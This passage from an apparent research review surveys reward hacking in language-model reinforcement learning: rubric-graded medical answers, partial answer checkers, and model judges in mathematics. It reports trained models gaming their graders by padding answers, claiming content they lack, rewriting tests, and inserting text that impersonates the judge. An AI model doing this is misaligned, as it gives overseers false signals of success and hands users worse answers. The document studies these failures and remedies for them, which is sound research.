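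The simulated customer needs checking too. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the two agreed every time. This is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of 74% would still produce the same result about one time in twenty. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) trained a model on simulated patient interviews and tested it both in simulation and with clinicians playing patients. The simulated evaluations could rank models, but they couldn't show how large the differences were or in which scenarios one model did better.

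### Missing information and the cost of supplying it

The shopping experiments give the clearest estimate of how much the judge's information matters. The chatbot could see the product table in every run, and the main change was whether the judge rated it before or after the outcome. Under reinforcement learning, rating after the outcome instead of before raised utility from −0.71 to 0.18, so most of the harm in this setting came from what the judge couldn't see.

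The QuALITY replication can't separate the effect of the judge's information from that of the model's in this way. With the new model and prompts, restoring the full story raised final accuracy from near chance to 72%, but both the reward model and the model being trained got the story. In the original study, correctness rose when the answer key replaced the reward models, presumably with the same shortened stories, which hints that the reward mattered too. A run that gave the full story only to the model being trained would show how much the judge's missing information matters.

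Better-informed human judges would be expensive. The original study paid $3 for each correct judgement on a question. At that price, the 8,525 judgements used for its task-specific reward model would cost about $26,000. Giving each judge a quarter of an hour, enough to read the passage once, would raise this to about $130,000 at the same rate per minute. Showing the full text to a reward model is likely to be much cheaper, but each of Chandna and colleagues' long-text runs still took eight A100 graphics processors about three days. They couldn't afford the run that would have separated the effect of the new model from that of the new prompts.

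Simulated hindsight also took fairly little computing in the shopping setting. Liang and colleagues needed four graphics processors to run the 70B model, more than two days to generate the comparisons, and one or two more days on a single processor for fine-tuning. Simulation would take more resources where nobody has a reliable table of outcomes to work from. Using real outcomes avoids that problem, and some businesses already collect them. A shop that records returns could use them as delayed ratings of its chatbot's advice, although some customers would have to receive bad advice before the shop could learn from it.

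## Medical answers graded by rubric

Developers rarely learn what happened to someone who asked a chatbot about chest pain. Most medical questions also have no answer key, because many different answers can be good. Rubric-based reinforcement learning instead grades answers against a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the method to medicine and science, and many other studies have since built on it.

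### How a rubric becomes a reward

In one training question from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria, with weights that add up to 233. Four of them are:

- lists concrete urgent warning signs (10 points)
- avoids stating a single certain diagnosis (9 points)
- says that the pain began after a car accident (8 points)
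- describes whiplash or neck strain as a common injury after a collision (7 points)

Training on this question has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, eight in this study.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or unmet.
3. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that were met and divides by the total, which gives a reward between 0 and 1.
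4. As in verifier-based training, the update reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

Some rubrics also have criteria with negative weights, which take points away for harmful or misleading content.

Repeating the user's account of the accident earns almost as many points as listing the warning signs. An answer that omits the warning signs but meets the other three criteria gets 24 of the 34 points.

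A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. Training needs many more rubrics, so language models usually write them, often from a reference answer.

A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. A better judge helps with the first problem, but even a perfect judge may still be grading against an incomplete rubric.

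### Credit for missing content

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers but had no influence on training.

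When grading the untrained model's answers, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria by the panel's majority verdict, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, about 5%. Because the untrained model met only about 29% of the criteria, roughly a third of the weak judge's credits were wrong, and a sixth of the strong judge's.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With the weak judge, the whole panel rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. Part of the increase may have come from the model running out of real improvements to make. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

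Training with the weak judge still improved the model's HealthBench score, which rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a model judge's credit depends on the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of the answers it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the judges still credited 93–95% of the answers they had credited before. In one example, a heart patient asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only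 that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

A flaw in the judge can leave a model worse than it was before training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a bonus for self-praise to the reward. The model trained with this bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

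### Making the judge harder to fool

A stronger judge costs more, and training calls the judge for every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini for training and kept Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, for occasional checks. As a remedy, they leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the score when that criterion is left out.

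On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout peaked at 31.2% according to the stronger judge, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. With about half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 31.5% and averaged 30.1% over the same steps. Dropout therefore mostly reduces the decline after the peak, and a developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would do at least as well as one who kept training with dropout.

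The training judge's scores keep rising past that peak, so they can't be used to locate it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap was smallest at step 250, the same step at which the panel's score peaked.

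Another remedy makes credit depend on evidence in the answer. Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score, so 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.2. Their method raised HealthBench-Hard scores by 2.5 to 3.2 points over the baselines. It also revises the rubrics during training and adds a reward based on a reading-comprehension test of the answer, so using the lowest score may account for only part of the gain.

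Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, had a judge quote a supporting passage for each criterion about content, then checked that the passage appeared in the answer. They did this only when grading finished models, so the results don't show how well it would work as a training reward. The check also confirms only that the answer contains the quoted words, and the answer can still be wrong.

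Wang, Shi and colleagues also found an extreme case of unsupported credit in science. One of their trained models had learned to describe its answers instead of writing them. Asked for a derivation in physics, it wrote that the derivation was present, factual and clearly labelled, and the judge gave it full marks. A keyword search flagged similar claims in 75% of the model's answers. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims and re-mark the flagged answers, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

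### Correct marks on an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the same three-model panel to compare the model trained under the strong judge with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

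| Untrained → trained | Prompts like those in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing facts that belong in it. During training, the answers went from meeting 26% of the safety-disclaimer criteria to meeting 60%, and their average length grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

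The longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. As an answer met more of the criteria about what to include, its number of incorrect claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of its claims that were incorrect did not (−0.01). The number of errors may matter more to a patient, since one wrong dose can do harm even if the rest of the answer is correct.

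The preference for the untrained model depends partly on the instructions. When judging without the rubric, the panel was told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it counts against the trained model's style. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and undesirable content. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of the HealthBench prompts.

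A rubric can directly reward a false statement. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the supplied evidence was not enough to determine whether a treatment prevented a disease. Under a rubric written by a language model, an answer that put the probability at exactly 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one.

### Points that make up for one another

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the rubrics omit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to adding up the points, because an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points on other criteria.

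The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and used HealthBench to measure coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each particular conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

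One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the agreed criteria. One criterion is that a referral to emergency care shouldn't be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking help.

The incentive was visible before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning raised the reward by about 1 point, so the effects of the needless test and the deleted advice are little more than noise.

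The study's own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. For the car accident, the groups are recognizing an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Each group also has a failure condition, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent.

If the criteria are met independently of one another, learning to meet one criterion raises the expected reward by

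(the group's share of the total weight) × (the probability that the answer meets every other criterion in the group)

The emergency group has about 25% of the weight. Going from never to always meeting one of its criteria adds 2.5 points out of 100 if answers meet all the others 10% of the time, and 23 points if they do so 90% of the time. Meeting a criterion therefore raises the score much more when answers usually meet the rest of the group.

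| Training of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Summed criteria, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
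| ProRubric plus a criterion for staying on the question | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so summing the criteria was part of the problem. Shortening the answers barely helped, though the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric and is much simpler.

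No version in the table returned to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds points across groups, so an answer that fails the emergency group can earn 75% of the reward. The rule within a group can also be too strict. For example, an answer that tells the user to go to hospital fails the emergency group if it doesn't also tell them not to eat or drink beforehand. The added criterion in the last row helped further, but it measures nearly the same thing as the appropriateness test.

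Supervised fine-tuning produced the highest appropriateness score, 66.3, by training the same model to imitate answers that a rubric had picked as the best of six. The fine-tuned model also scored 35.1 on HealthBench, slightly above ProRubric. Some of this gain may come from the quality of the model that wrote the answers, but the result still suggests that a rubric is safer for choosing among existing answers than as a reward that a model can optimize for hundreds of steps. However, accuracy on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5% after fine-tuning.

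### Checking the model judges

The reference judges in these experiments are language models too. On HealthBench's physician-labelled examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. These are balanced F1 scores, which account for both credit wrongly withheld and credit wrongly given. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1, the usual HealthBench judge, matches or exceeds average physician agreement in five of seven themes.

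This is good evidence that models can apply a clear criterion about as well as physicians do. It is weaker evidence that they can do so on the trained models' answers, which are far longer than ordinary ones and were optimized against a similar judge. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used is also not clearly better than their strong training judge. On about 3,200 expert labels, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on a similar measure, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. So when the panel and the strong judge disagree, the panel is not necessarily right.

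The size of the effects depends heavily on the judge. When Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, scored the answers, the summed reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lowered appropriateness by 8 points rather than 28 and raised coverage by 18 rather than 5.5. Appropriateness fell under all three judges, by 19 points with GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna also compared the answers blind, without a rubric, and preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of the medical pairs where they had a consistent preference.

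Rubric training can work well in other subjects. In the same comparison, both judges preferred the trained model for writing in at least 98% of such pairs. Results on tests with answer keys are mixed. Training with science rubrics raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, from 41.1% to 44.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 42.9% to 49.8%. Training the smaller model with medical rubrics lowered its MedQA accuracy from 65.2% to 62.6%, while ProRubric left it at 65.1%. Fan and Yoon report that their method scored 6 to 20 points higher than ordinary rubric training on PubMedQA, which tests whether a model can answer questions from medical abstracts.

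Physicians have mostly checked the rubrics rather than the answers of the models trained on them. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts rated criteria built from the consensus of several drafts as more clinically relevant than criteria from a single generator. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians edited draft rubrics for 7,034 questions, and models trained on the edited rubrics scored higher on benchmarks than models trained on the drafts.

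In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) used rubric training to raise a model's accuracy on heart-related HealthBench criteria from 36% to 50%. They also asked a clinician to rate the trained model's answers. The clinician judged 61% clinically acceptable, 63% ready for patients and fewer than 2% unsafe. With only one rater, the results don't show how far other clinicians would agree.

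Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor the ProRubric study had physicians compare answers from before and after training. A blind comparison of a few hundred pairs would test the reported fall in quality more directly than another model judge could. It would also show whether physicians mark answers down for the extra length as much as the model judges do.

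## Checkers that inspect only part of the answer

Like an incomplete rubric, a program that checks answers may pass an answer after inspecting only part of what the task requires. Moya and colleagues built a small task that makes the effect of this flaw easy to measure. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing digits, such as 1 → 21 and 2 → 12, and six digits to replace. Under this rule, 122112 becomes 211212212112. The checker compares only the last two digits, so it accepts 1,024 answers here, only one of which is correct.

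Each prompt also contains a hint in which only the last two digits are right, so a model can pass by copying it. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the checker rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 answers per round. On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56% to 98%. Correctness fell in all five runs, and also when they started from a different fine-tuning mixture.

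### When the accepted-error share grows

Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an answer and q the accepted-error share. If the checker accepts every correct answer, correctness is p(1 − q), and for small changes

change in correctness = (1 − q) × (change in p) − p × (change in q)

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of answers, and 25% of the accepted answers are wrong. If acceptance rises by one point and the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same, correctness rises by 0.75 points. If that share also rises by more than about 0.94 points, correctness falls.

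The reward depends only on p, so it doesn't directly favor a higher or lower q, the accepted-error share, but training can still change q. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt: a correct one, a wrong one that the checker accepts, and one that it rejects. Training reinforces both accepted answers whenever they come up, so the more frequent of the two gains more. In this simple case, q grows exactly when the accepted wrong answer is more likely than the correct one.

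A real model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so reinforcing one answer changes the probability of others. Moya and colleagues divide the outputs into correct answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the log of the group's probability, which is the direction in which a small parameter change makes that group more likely fastest. The accepted-error share grows if and only if

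(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The product on the left, called leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. This would happen in the digit task if the model learned to get the last two digits right by copying them from the hint, because it would also copy the ten digits before them. Leakage is negative when learning to avoid rejected answers also helps the model avoid accepted errors.

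The other term, called hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q, because accepted errors account for more of the reinforcement as they become more common. An increase in q can therefore make q grow faster.

In one simulation, a simple model chose among 48 possible answers to each prompt. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the share should grow at first only if it starts above 25%. When the share started at 10%, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Moya and colleagues then changed only the features of the rejected answers. This lowered leakage to −3, and correctness no longer fell when the share started at 30%. Two models with the same accuracy and the same number of accepted errors can therefore respond differently to the same checker.

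The condition describes a single moment in training, and its terms change as the model learns. The theory also assumes exact gradients and a fixed checker that never rejects correct answers. If the checker does reject some, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors decline.

The digit experiment also made the error unusually easy to find. Every prompt contained a wrong answer that the checker would accept, and the fine-tuning had taught the model to copy it. Both starting models already produced more accepted errors than correct answers. The fall to 2.2% shows how bad the outcome can be, but it doesn't show how often a partial checker would cause it.

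### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that accepted errors may go undetected even if a developer saves every prompt, answer, reward and parameter update.

Two runs can have the same starting model, checker and random choices but different goals. In the first, the developer cares only about the last two digits, so every accepted answer is correct. In the second, all twelve digits matter. The checker gives the same rewards in both runs, so the model gets the same updates and writes the same answers. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore give the same result for both, so if it raises an alarm about the second run, it also raises a false alarm about the first.

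Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help training remove them. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" on all the accepted answers would leave the record unchanged, so the record gives no basis for guessing whether a particular answer is correct, and an update meant to reduce errors could reduce correct answers instead. The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model has the same limitation, because it restricts how much the model changes without regard to which answers are correct.

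The proof covers only methods whose only evidence about correctness is the checker's rewards. It doesn't apply to someone who reads the replacement rule in the prompt, because they can work out all twelve digits and see which answers are wrong.

### What audits add

In the digit task, an audit compares all twelve digits of an accepted answer with the correct ones. Moya and colleagues use the audits to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors more likely, then subtract those changes from the ordinary update. When they audit a random quarter of the accepted answers, they count each error they find four times. The estimate is then right on average, though noisier than with full auditing.

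They also remove any part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either correct answers or accepted errors, so when the correction reduces accepted errors, correct answers then increase by the same amount. Accepted errors decline if the correction outweighs the push from the checker's reward.

| Test results | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
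| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Checker alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run. At the same audit rate, a simpler correction that doesn't try to preserve acceptance eventually did just as well, reaching 96.1% correctness. The more elaborate correction mainly worked faster. With full auditing, it reached 85% correctness after five rounds, while the simpler one reached 66%.

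These audits took no expert time and were always right, because a program could compute the full answer. A developer with such a program would normally use it as the checker. Where audits need an expert, 72 of them may still be practical, but the experiment doesn't show how many a larger model would need or how well the correction would work if some audits were wrong. The experiment also gave every accepted answer a chance of being audited, and the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of error that the audits never reach.

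### Errors that models find without a planted hint

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a test of inductive reasoning. The prompt describes several trains, labels each one eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the output assigns the right label to each train, so a model can pass by copying the labels from the prompt and listing the eastbound trains by name. Some outputs disguised the list as a rule that named particular cars.

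To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran the check again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 Nano passed the original check with a list 184 times and found a real rule for 3% of the tasks. GPT-5 Mini, at its highest reasoning effort, used a list 59 times, and GPT-5 used one once. Across all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 Mini never used a list at low reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort.

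Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to verifier-based training, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never produced them. This comparison is weak evidence because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three OLMo models with verifier-based training didn't produce lists either. The third, OLMo 3.1 32B, had more of this training than OLMo 3 32B and used a list 13 times.

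In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo 3 7B for about 500 steps, one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. With the original check, the model's scores on the two checks diverged at about step 250, and the gap reached roughly 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. Changing the checker removed this error without any audits, but only because the researchers already knew what the error looked like.

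The starting model can matter as much as the checker. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models could edit both the file containing the numbers and target and the file containing the test. They could therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, two learned to cheat.

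They then fine-tuned the other six models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. All of these solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't learned to cheat before, cheated on 96% of the problems by the end of training. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. In a separate experiment with three smaller models, cheating started later when 5% of the fine-tuning examples cheated than when 10% or 20% did. This fits the growth condition, in which a higher initial share of accepted errors makes further growth more likely.

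Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating then stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any remedy they tried. This filtering requires a reliable way to detect cheating, but only once, on a fixed set of examples. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning also worked fairly well. In this task, a program can detect cheating by looking for forbidden changes to the files, without knowing the right answer.

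On the same task, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested adding a reward learned from demonstrations, a tenth of which contained cheating. The resulting model cheated very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward.

### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi use a short calculation to explain why random checker errors are usually less harmful than systematic ones. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects correct answers with probability b, whatever the answers look like. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is

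J = 1 − a − b

If a is 10% and b is 20%, J is 0.7. The average update still favours correct answers, but at 70% of its normal strength. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero the average update favours wrong answers.

J can mislead when the checker's errors are systematic, meaning that some feature of the answer triggers them. In the digit task, before reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 56% of the wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, so J was about 0.44. If the errors were random, a J of 0.44 would predict slower improvement. But the model learned to copy the hint, the checker ended up accepting more than 99% of the model's wrong answers, and J fell almost to zero.

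*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared the effects of particular systematic checker errors by training models on decimal sums. In some runs, the checker also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that ordinary training reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and the model mostly added the word to valid reasoning. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code that it couldn't run and then made up the output.

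To predict such outcomes, the study measured how often each trigger phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Among phrases that went with worse answers, common ones caused collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear. The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In another experiment, a checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, and accuracy levelled off below its normal value. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer let through fewer errors at first but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

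Systematic rejections were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy then improved.

Using a correct checker occasionally also helped. Using one every tenth step let the models that had levelled off keep improving, while preventing collapse required one every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct working.

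Systematic errors don't always grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete software tests inflated the training reward, but the errors they accepted didn't become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems barely changed. Random errors can also do serious damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, so most of the evidence comes from one model family.

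### Testing a checker before training

Developers can look for these weaknesses before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) fuzzes the checker, running it on many generated outputs to find ones it wrongly accepts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) also measures which weaknesses damage a model.

In their task, rules allow or block an action, such as a tool request, based on ten features. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that would settle the decision. It then scores an explanation by combining precision (the fraction of cited features that matter) with recall (the fraction of a minimal set that the explanation cites).

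Suppose three features settle a decision and the model's explanation cites eight, including those three. Precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the combined score is 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision would give this explanation full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the exact check and with seven kinds of degraded checker. The model's true score before reinforcement learning was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

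| Checker used for the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Tests only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Tests only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a version of the rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
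| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency and recall checkers, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The sufficiency checker gave one of these models 0.940 when its true score was 0.667. With the decision-only checker, nearly every answer already stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update.

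Before training, the researchers ran each checker on pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The decision-only checker did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the sufficiency checker did so 21% of the time. The checker that merged related features did so only 3% of the time and did little harm. A checker with inaccurate scores can therefore still train a model well if it ranks the answers correctly.

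Arunkumar and colleagues also conclude that checkers that score explanations too high do more harm than those that score them too low. The final scores alone don't establish this, since the checker with 15% random misreading usually scored too low and did about as much damage as the sufficiency checker. That was a lot of noise, because with ten features, a 15% misreading rate meant at least one was misread in about 80% of explanations. The conclusion depends on adjusting for how often each checker ranked answers wrongly and how many training steps produced an update, after which overscoring did 2.3 times as much damage as underscoring (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3).

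In a repeat of the experiment with different training software, training with the sufficiency checker again led to lower true scores than training with the exact check in all ten runs. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations tested accounted for why it was smaller. A test before training can therefore show a developer that a checker rewards padding, but it can't yet predict how much worse the model will get.

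## Mathematics: model judges, answer keys and formal proofs

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studies models trained on a judge's verdicts. In one example, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A small language model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A larger model acting as judge accepted the answer.

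An answer key would reject 31 but accept a solution that wrongly gave Peter 9 pictures and Quincy 27, because the total is still 41. A program that checks formal proofs would reject both solutions. But if the person who translated the problem into formal language mistakenly wrote that Quincy drew 20 more pictures than Randy, the program would accept a proof that the total is 38.

A fourth target keeps the model judge but adds a critic that looks for mistakes in the solution before the judge decides. Mathematics is a good subject for comparing these targets because researchers can hide the answer key during training and use it afterwards to count the errors the judge accepted.

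### A model judge with no answer key

Wang trained models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge was given each problem and solution but no reference answer, and it didn't change during training. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's test answers rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. At least 42% of the accepted answers were therefore wrong before training, and at least 73% were wrong after it.

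A 7-billion-parameter judge did less harm, with acceptance rising from 47% to 58% while accuracy stayed at 33%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell to 2% and the judge accepted almost everything.

Training on the answer key raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 5 points, while none of the judges produced a detectable gain. The smaller model didn't clearly improve with the key either, so the judges could have caused its drop in accuracy but don't account for its lack of improvement.

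Some researchers attribute this kind of reward hacking to the gap in ability between the model and its judge. In Wang's experiments, the judge's accuracy seemed to matter more. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less by the end. The 0.5-billion-parameter model also learned to fool its 3-billion-parameter judge 2.6 times sooner than the larger model fooled its 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger advantage over its model. Wang couldn't separate the two explanations statistically with only 12 pairings, and the judge was at least as large as the model in 11 of them.

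Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a model that becomes better than its judge at solving problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the AIME, a US school mathematics competition with numerical answers. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

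For each solution, the researchers sampled eight verdicts from the judge and used the share of favourable ones as the reward. Accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the answers fell steadily.

The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge often repeated the solution's steps and accepted unjustified claims.

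Tricks like these work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why the model's reward from the judge carried over well from training problems to new ones, while its reward from an answer key dropped much more. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the model's behaviour on many others.

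Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster. When the model had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

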